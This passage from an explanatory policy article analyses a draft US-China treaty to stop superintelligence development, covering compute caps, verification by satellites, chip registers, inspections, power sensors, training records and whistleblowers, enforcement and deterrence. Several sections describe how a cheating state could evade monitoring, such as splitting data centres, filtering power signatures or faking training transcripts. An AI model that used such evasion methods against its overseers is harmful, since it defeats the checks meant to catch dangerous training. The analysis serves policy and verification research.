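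Members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or even teaching prohibited research, which many researchers would find the hardest part to accept. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a treaty that capped only computation would soon fail. They point out that since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it. The courts have never settled whether that rule violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on AI research would affect far more people. About 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, by the drafters' estimate, and some 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

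#### Costs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They consider all this better than a race that might kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% could reasonably disagree.

They also admit that the political will doesn't exist. The American government, which is tightening limits on China's access to chips, would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The drafters therefore propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding limits later. The incident channel could be a first step of this kind, though neither government has said it intends to go further.

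### Why a fixed cap weakens over time

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap of C allows as much progress after t years as

C × r^t

would have allowed at the start. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of r = 3. If AI speeds up AI research, r could be higher. The table shows how much a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would really allow.

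| Years after signing | If r = 3 | If r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

After two years, the same legal limit permits nine times as much effective training at the historical rate and 36 times as much at the faster rate. To stay as strict as it was at first, the treaty would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 in the first case and 2.8 × 10^22 in the second.

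The limit for unsupervised training has the same problem. After about 4.2 years at the historical rate, or 2.6 years at the faster rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP could produce a model that first took 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with 16 chips could then train such a model in a week without asking permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 7 on its own.

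The calculation assumes that research continues as before, but the draft's research rules are meant to prevent that. A cap might also slow the improvement by itself. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the past gain appears only in large training runs, so methods for small models have improved more slowly. But a treaty shouldn't rely on this, because researchers could focus on small models once large ones were illegal.

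The draft lets the head of the Technical Body tighten a cap immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the cap loose by doing nothing. A safer rule would lower the cap by two-thirds every year unless both countries agreed that methods had improved more slowly, but it would also forbid more and more of chip owners' ordinary work.

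### What past treaties suggest

States have often agreed to limit dangerous technology, sometimes to less than they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. In the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. Scher and colleagues say these precedents show that states can adopt such limits, but not that similar limits would work for AI.

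Rivals tend to compete in whatever a treaty leaves out. The naval treaty limited the number of battleships but not cruisers, so the navies built more cruisers. A 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, and both countries put more warheads on their missiles. The American Minuteman III carried three. A cap on computation would likewise push developers to improve their training methods. These precedents are the best historical argument for restricting research as well.

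Limits also work better when they apply to something measurable. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and outsiders could estimate the size of a test from its shock waves. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A treaty that banned "dangerous AI research" without numbers or a list of techniques would be open to the same abuse.

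Chemical weapons show that a ban can coexist with a large civilian industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids chemicals according to their purpose, so a city can use chlorine to clean its water but an army can't use it to kill people. Purpose is harder to see in AI, because a company might train a general model for medical research and later use the same model to design better AI systems.

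Nuclear treaties are a poor model for AI in other ways too. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb has stayed much the same for decades, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year. A thief can copy a stolen model as often as their computers allow, which is impossible with a bomb. Governments built the bombs themselves, while private companies with customers and shareholders build AI.

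The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states low, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived those failures, but it would not survive a single comparable failure with superintelligence if Scher and colleagues are right. If they are wrong, and a superintelligent system would be dangerous but containable, a treaty that worked about as well as the nuclear one might be good enough.

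The comparison is least encouraging on timing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than seven weeks later, so a binding limit can closely follow a confidence-building measure. But both came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had convinced the two leaders that their countries could easily have destroyed each other. Trump and Xi have set up their channel without going through a comparable crisis.

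## How an agreement could be checked

The nuclear test ban of 1963 covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from far away. It still allowed underground tests, partly because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, and its limits in 1963 helped determine what the two sides agreed to ban.

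A limit on AI training would face the same constraint. The parties would have to find every large group of AI chips and learn what those chips were doing. Chips are harder to find when the limit is low, and their use is harder to check when their owner has secrets to protect. The table starts with the least intrusive method.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets at risk | State in 2026 |
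|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Small, hidden or scattered sites | Few | In use |
| Chip sales records | Who bought how many chips | Smuggled chips and old stock | Customers and orders | Partial records, but no international register |
| Data-centre inspection | The number and type of chips, and hidden rooms | What the chips compute | Layout and security of the site | Routine for nuclear sites, not for AI |
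| Devices on networks or chips | Undeclared work at a known site | Unknown sites, and work too small to measure | Models and data, if a device can spy | Designs, laboratory work and a demonstration |
| Training records | A false account of a training run | Runs on chips that keep no records | Models, data and methods | Research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows | Small, loyal teams | Anything an insider knows | Used in other fields, ready to adapt |

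### Satellites and electricity

Satellite images can show the equipment that cools a building's chips, but not the chips themselves. A state can collect these images without the other country's permission, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) counts them among the methods that a state can use alone.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why images reveal large sites better than small ones. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few ordinary buildings of that size have such equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

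Their main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

The size of site that a cheater needs depends on the cap:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

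Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

| Size of the run | Chips | Power | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Probably, if the owner doesn't hide or divide it |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Probably not |
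| 10^24 FLOP | About 290 | 0.4 megawatts | No |

Satellites can't be relied on to check compliance with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, like the one in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, because the chips for a training run that reached the cap could fit in three containers.

A developer could cheat even under a cap of 10^26 FLOP. It could divide the 29,000 chips among five sites of about 8 megawatts each, if it could train one model across all of them. Or it could train more slowly at a single 10-megawatt site, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 13 months.

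Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and refrigerated warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. There are millions of mid-size commercial customers with loads near 0.1 megawatts. If a program searched a million of them for one illegal data centre and wrongly flagged 1%, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 buildings with no illegal data centre.

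The verifying state would also need help from the utility company or from spies. Wasil and colleagues point out that a cheater could put the data centre inside a power plant, where nobody would notice the extra load, or build it underground and pump the heat into a lake.

### Chip sales records

A state that can't find a data centre may still be able to find out who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips.

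Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as the chips in the example, they could support about 35 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 3,500 runs of 10^24. Nobody is likely to own all of them, but a cheater could break the lower cap with one in every 3,500 of the missing chips.

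New chips are much easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could therefore track chips as the draft treaty requires. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, though one could become feasible if illegal projects needed fewer or simpler chips.

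The US State Department already checks the buyers of American military equipment before and after shipment, under a programme called Blue Lantern. An equivalent for AI chips would expose commercial information, such as how many chips a company had ordered, but not models or training methods.

Governments have a reason to start a register of chips before they agree on any limit, because each year without one adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

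### Inspecting a data centre

Once a state declares a data centre, foreign inspectors can compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared list, look for signs of tampering and check the building plans for hidden rooms. They can also seal equipment so that nobody can move it without leaving a trace, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI governance.

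Inspections can be regular, continuous or at short notice. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of a site it suspects.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one, and that the two may differ only in code and data. Inspectors who stay on site and can see the work schedule will learn more than occasional visitors, including more of the owner's secrets.

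Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that although many of the ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, physical inspections can often take their place. In the simplest case, inspectors watch the owner switch the chips off and make sure they stay off. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a rule that allows some computation. Most proposals let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish using a model from training one.

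Military data centres are the hardest to check, since few governments would admit a rival's inspectors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) advise states to keep AI facilities away from advanced weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that a later inspection of the chips wouldn't expose anything else.

### Devices on networks and chips

Devices could watch a data centre continuously without a foreign inspector reading the owner's files. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include three kinds in their six layers of verification:

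- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by states.

The six layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a cheater who defeats one still faces the others. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and the layers were fully independent, a cheater would escape all six 1.6% of the time. But a hidden site with old chips would have no security features, taps or sensors that inspectors could read, which would leave three layers and raise the chance of escape to 12.5%.

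#### Features inside the chip

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets them prove which program they ran and process data that even the machine's operator can't read. In principle, a chip could use this to report what it ran without revealing the model.

A chip's owner has physical access to it and can take their time attacking it. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. Two rival states would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. Replacing four million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

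#### Network taps

Separate devices can be simpler, and engineers can add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one at the gateway through which all traffic enters and leaves. The device would record the time and calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If the verifier later asked, the owner would have to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic.

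This design is schematic and only tests whether the owner told the truth about the work. Someone else has to decide whether the treaty allows that work. Taps between individual chips would reveal more than a gateway would, but Baker and colleagues say manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips.

A tap could also spy on the owner or sabotage the data centre. To reduce these risks, both states could agree on one open design, inspect random samples of the devices and keep them off the internet.

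#### Power sensors

Training produces a pattern in power use that sensors can detect. The chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall at regular intervals. Answering users' requests doesn't produce the same regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) frames detection as a statistical test, in which a verifier looks for this pattern in the power use of a whole site. In one illustration, the pattern repeats 0.9 times a second during training and 0.5 times a second during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

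The site's electrical equipment can suppress frequencies close to the beat before they reach the meter. The verifier then won't see the beat, although the rest of the power record looks normal. An operator might do this on purpose.

A sensor closer to the chip needs less of that equipment, but a large site would need thousands of sensors. Researchers have begun to collect the data for them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current supplied to Nvidia H200 chips, including some chips that were training a model while supposedly serving users. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites work by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari on detecting hidden training from telemetry, the routine measurements that computers collect about themselves. A method that works on a few test machines whose operators cooperate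 could still fail against a government that is trying to evade detection.

Verifiers can also use sensors to estimate how much computation a site did, then subtract the declared work and ask the owner to explain the rest. Small errors in the estimate matter a lot when the cap is low. If a site has 100,000 chips and the estimate is off by 1%, the owner could hide the work of 1,000 chips. In 100 days, those chips would do about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

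#### Checking without seeing

Harack and colleagues propose a way for rivals to test each other's work while both keep their secrets:

1. Trusted hardware in the developer's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a code that identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The developer later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code, run the verifier's tests and release only the results.

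The verifier has secrets too, because a developer who had seen a test could train the model to pass it.

Partners can already do some of this checking. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without having to hand the data over. But all three wanted the demonstration to succeed, and Harack doubts that current confidential computing would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

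In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify that data centres follow rules on what they compute, but that states probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might build separate verification devices within several months, while new features inside chips would take years to design and spread. The five-year estimate assumes that governments pay for the work, so the five years don't begin with research papers alone.

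### Checking training records

Shavit's proposal goes further into the developer's work, since inspectors would check how a model came to exist. It has four steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the developer which transcript explains each snapshot.
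4. Both sides check, on secure computers, that the training described in the transcript would have produced the snapshot.

The transcript could show how much computation the run used, whether the data included instructions for hacking and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. The developer would give inspectors hashes instead of the files, but would still have to store sensitive data it might prefer to delete.

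Random selection makes this efficient. If a fraction f of the chips took part in an illegal run and inspectors examine n chips, their chance of picking at least one of those chips is

1 − (1 − f)^n

At a declared site with 100,000 chips, an illegal run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would use 29% of the chips, and a random sample of nine would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those in use for the run. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period would use only 0.29%, so inspectors would need to sample about 1,030 chips for the same chance. Checking that many would be a lot of work but feasible, so a low cap is much easier to enforce at a known site than at a hidden one.

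The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise an illegal snapshot. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might invent a transcript for training that never took place, and nobody has a complete defence against this. Repeating honest work can also give slightly different results, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Inspectors therefore need either exactly repeatable calculations or a tolerance small enough that a cheater can't exploit it.

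Older chips are another gap, because hundreds of thousands were already in use in 2023 without the security features that the snapshots need. A developer can also copy a finished model and hide the copy, so inspectors who come every six months could prove that a 100-day training run had broken the rules and still be too late to stop anyone from using the model.

### Insiders as a layer of verification

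An insider can report a site that no satellite has found, or a fake transcript that passed every test. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, called this kind of reporting "societal verification". In the 1990s he proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require each state to give its citizens the legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. A worker who spoke to foreign inspectors would then be obeying national law. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to a worker's own government or employer.

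#### The Soviet case

Vladimir Pasechnik showed how much one insider can reveal about a secret weapons programme. He directed a Leningrad institute within Biopreparat, an organisation that hid Soviet biological weapons research behind civilian biotechnology. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a trip to France and told British intelligence that the programme was far larger than Western governments had believed.

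An anthrax outbreak had already given the United States and Britain a serious clue. It killed at least 66 people in 1979 in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise. Pasechnik could name institutes and explain what they did. The two governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited several of the sites, though their hosts hid much of the evidence. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, the same year that another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States.

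By the time Pasechnik spoke, Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years. A report that late would be almost useless in AI, where an illegal training run might take a few months.

#### The chance of at least one report

If N people know about a violation and each independently has a chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each staff member has a 0.1% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, a project with 500 staff has a 39% chance of exposure each year, and one with 50 staff has a 5% chance. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the real figure may be much lower. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Grimes estimated this figure from three secrets that eventually came out: the NSA's surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study and failures in the FBI's forensic work. His lowest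 estimate was about 4 in a million.

| Chance that one person reports in a year | 500 staff | 50 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 5% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes) | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The rate for Biopreparat appears similarly low. Estimates of its staff run as high as about 30,000. If it had that many for 15 years before one of them exposed it to the West, the rate was about 2 per million people per year. Most of the staff probably knew too little to report anything useful, so the rate among those who understood the programme must have been higher. Grimes's estimate may be too low for the same reason, because he counted many people who may not have known the secret. But he studied only secrets that came out, which makes his estimate of p too high for secrets in general.

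None of these cases had a treaty that invited people to report. A verification programme would try to raise p, and Baker and colleagues describe how. Each developer would regularly send many of its employees to a nearby building that the verifier controlled. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Inside, an employee could read what the developer had declared about the employee's own work and say whether it was true. Both sides would agree beforehand on which questions were allowed, to protect trade secrets. The programme could also offer rewards and asylum.

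#### Why independence fails

The formula treats each worker's decision as independent of the others', but colleagues have the same managers, hear the same justifications and face the same threats. A government can also choose staff for their loyalty. Suppose that in nine out of ten secret projects nobody would report, while in the tenth each worker has a 1% chance of doing so in a year. The average chance per worker is still 0.1%, but the chance that a randomly chosen project with 500 staff is exposed falls from 39% to about 10%, because all the willing reporters work in a tenth of the projects.

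One person's report may persuade others to confirm it, as happened when Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic backed his account. A project that has to deceive inspectors also needs more accomplices than one that doesn't. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees could report it too.

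Insiders can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for invading the country in 2003. Inspectors should therefore check an insider's report before any penalty is imposed.

### Fewer human witnesses

Large AI projects have had many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists generally leave out people such as data centre builders and guards, who might notice an undeclared site.

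Automation shrinks that group. If AI systems took over the work of 450 people in a team of 500, the yearly chance of a report would drop from 39% to 5%, even if the remaining 50 were as willing to speak as before. They might well be less willing, since a state that needs only 50 people can choose them more carefully. The danger would also be greatest then, because a company whose research is mostly automated may be close to recursive self-improvement.

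The project would still need some people to order it, connect the power and replace broken machines. But an electrician may not know what the chips are computing, and the few researchers who do know would be easy to watch.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating state could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would become witnesses. An AI system might also mistakenly report innocent work or invent a violation, and a government seems unlikely to let a rival's inspectors communicate with the systems that run its most secret research.

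### Could insiders in closed states report safely?

Pasechnik spoke after he had left the Soviet Union. Someone who stays in a closed state takes a far greater risk. Chinese law allows the death penalty in serious cases of passing state secrets abroad. Even a worker who escapes may leave behind relatives the government can punish. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995. He went home the next year after being promised safety and was killed within days.

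Interviews don't remove the risk. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Few scientists agreed to talk without a government official or a tape recorder in the room. The refusals looked suspicious, but after the invasion investigators found no active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A scientist's silence in a closed state is therefore weak evidence either way, because innocent people may also be afraid to talk.

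Compulsory interviews for all relevant staff would protect people better than a hotline, since nobody would draw attention by attending. The state would still choose which staff to list for interview and could coach them beforehand. Inspectors could compare the list with published research and ask questions that only a specialist could answer. But they could not protect anyone after the visit, and a government that suspected one person in a group of 50 might punish several.

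This difference between countries could make an agreement harder to negotiate. If American workers reported violations at a rate of 0.1% a year and Chinese workers at Grimes's rate, a secret project with 500 staff would have a 39% chance of exposure each year in the United States and a 0.2% chance in China. American negotiators would have good reason to demand more inspections and monitoring devices to compensate. The gap might be smaller in practice, because a secret American project would also be classified and its workers could face prosecution for talking. An agreement would have to work even if no insider in either country came forward.

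## What happens if a state cheats or stays out

Suppose a customs record or a defector suggests that a member of an AI treaty is secretly training a forbidden model. The other members have to check the report and act on it before the training finishes, because afterwards the state can copy the model and hide the copies. Breakout time is how long a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it decides to break or leave the agreement. For a training run,

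breakout time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

A state with 100,000 hidden chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. It would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues in about seven hours.

Breakout could take much longer if superintelligence needs more computation. The same chips would need about 290 days for 10^27 FLOP and nearly eight years for 10^28. They would also be hard to hide at one site, because they would draw around 140 megawatts. A state might spread them across several sites, or it might expel the inspectors from a declared data centre and openly use the chips there.

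### From a complaint to a penalty

Scher and colleagues borrowed much of their procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortened the deadlines. The last column of the table shows how long each step might take if everyone moved fast. Where the draft sets no deadline, the time is a guess.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline in the draft | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | Any member with a concern | The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days | 5 days |
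| Special inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision | 2 days to get in, 3 to inspect |
| Finding of a violation | The Executive Council | None | 2 days |
| Penalties | The council can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions | None | Weeks or longer |
| Force | Any member, with a council review afterwards | None | Hours to days |

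Raising a suspected violation in private first gives an innocent state a chance to explain and lets the accuser protect its spies, but it also alerts a guilty state, which can then speed up its work.

In the fast case, a finding takes 12 days, so the other members would have to become suspicious by day 17 to get one before a 29-day run ended. If they typically needed 30 days to notice anything, they would need a breakout time of at least 42 days. Inspectors would then have to be confident that no state had hidden more than about 69,000 chips. To prevent a run of 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 6,900 chips.

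The fast case also assumes that the accused state doesn't block the inspection. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty would do better to copy that rule. The draft already guards against harassment by limiting these inspections to 20 a year in any one country. But even the stronger rule may not be enough, since no member of the chemical convention requested a surprise inspection in its first 25 years. An accuser who turns out to be wrong looks foolish and may face a retaliatory request.

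During the 24 hours before inspectors get in, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. They could stop a lorry full of chips, but a model would be easier to smuggle out, because a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fit on a drive the size of a phone.

Penalties have usually taken years. American officials told Russia in 2013 that they believed one of its missiles violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment site in August 2002, but the UN Security Council didn't impose its first sanctions on Iran until December 2006. Those sanctions helped produce the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Slow penalties can therefore work against a slow violation, but they wouldn't get a data centre switched off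 within 29 days.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that members have no technical way to stop each other's AI development. Great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, since the material penalties would be minor. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others, and Finke is unsure whether a state with advanced AI would still gain much from trade with states that lacked it.

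### The use of force

The draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, from cyberattacks to seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The member needs credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. It must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. It has to announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

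A country whose data centre has just been bombed may not keep that promise, especially if it denies the accusation. The Executive Council would review the attack, but an attacker with a seat on the council could block a finding against itself.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The draft's supporters can point to later cases in which states acted anyway. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But an attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous, because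 Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Leaving openly

A state can also give notice and leave. North Korea refused a special nuclear inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The sanctions that followed didn't make it stop. The other parties had more than three years to respond between the withdrawal and the test, but if a state with 100,000 chips left an AI treaty, they might have only a month.

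The draft therefore requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it still has no right to do what the treaty forbids, and members may attack it if it tries to build superintelligence.

Finke recommends only four months' notice before withdrawal, because members might need to leave to stay ahead of a country that never joined. That country could buy enough chips for a very large training run and start building a data centre, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A longer notice period would delay members' response to an outsider, but it would give them more protection from a rival that leaves. A departing superpower would probably be more dangerous than a newcomer with one data centre, so the longer period seems the better default.

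Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or make every new AI chip depend on a licence that several countries must keep renewing. They could also put important data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize them. A kill switch might cut the response time from weeks to minutes, but either government could use it in a quarrel over trade or Taiwan, and hackers might learn to trigger it. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

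### Deterrence instead of a treaty

If the great powers can't agree on limits, they might still restrain one another with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. They argue that one state's superintelligence would threaten every other state, whether its makers lost control of it or used it to dominate. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. They could start by covertly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would have little reason to race for dominance.

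Unlike a treaty, deterrence needs no negotiations, shared inspectors or votes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. That prediction is plausible, but threats would keep the peace only if rivals can see the project and know which step would trigger an attack, sabotage works, and the conflict stays limited.

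Rivals can monitor a state's AI projects because large data centres are easy to see, and spies can hack a developer or recruit its staff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to make their data centres more transparent to one another. But rivals might miss the decisive advance if it is a new training method that changes nothing outside the building. Better security also makes verification harder, because the measures that stop a rival from stealing a model also stop it from confirming that the model is harmless.

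Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack, while AI progress is gradual. A developer that automates 40% of its research one year and 50% the next hasn't obviously crossed a line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues also work, holds that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it. It concludes that MAIM as first proposed doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did propose that states announce in advance how they would escalate. That would tell a rival what to expect after crossing the line, but the states would still have to choose a line that both could observe. A cap on training computation would be arbitrary, but it would at least set the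 line at a specific number.

**Effective sabotage.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently, but still considers it a promising alternative to a race. Suppose an attack on day 20 of a 29-day training run destroys half the chips, but the state has a saved copy of the partly trained model. The remaining nine days of work take 18, so the run finishes on day 38. Destroying every chip would delay the run much longer, by at least the months needed to build and equip a new data centre. A rival can also attack repeatedly. The threat of further attacks might discourage the state from continuing the project, but it might also lead the state to continue in secret. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to begin a secret and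 more determined nuclear weapons programme.

If developers made their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, a situation *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that great powers facing such a shift in power have sometimes started preventive wars. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. This might make retaliation less likely, but it could also make leaders more willing to strike.

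These conditions affect one another. Let p be the chance that a rival's project would end in its dominance or a catastrophe, s the chance that a strike would prevent this, and q the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. A government that considers the two outcomes equally bad should strike only if

p × s > q

If a strike has a 50% chance of working and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, it reduces the overall risk only if the rival's project has more than a 20% chance of causing a comparable catastrophe. The rival will ignore a government's threats if it thinks the government puts that chance at 5%. If the government wrongly estimates 30%, it may strike a harmless project and start a war.

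The draft treaty ultimately relies on the same threat to attack data centres, but it gives states several chances to discover a mistake first, including the five-day explanation and the inspection. Deterrence therefore looks more useful as a backstop to an agreement than as a replacement for one. Deterrence would also exist without an agreement, so the measures that make it safer are worth having either way.

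### Chip export controls as leverage

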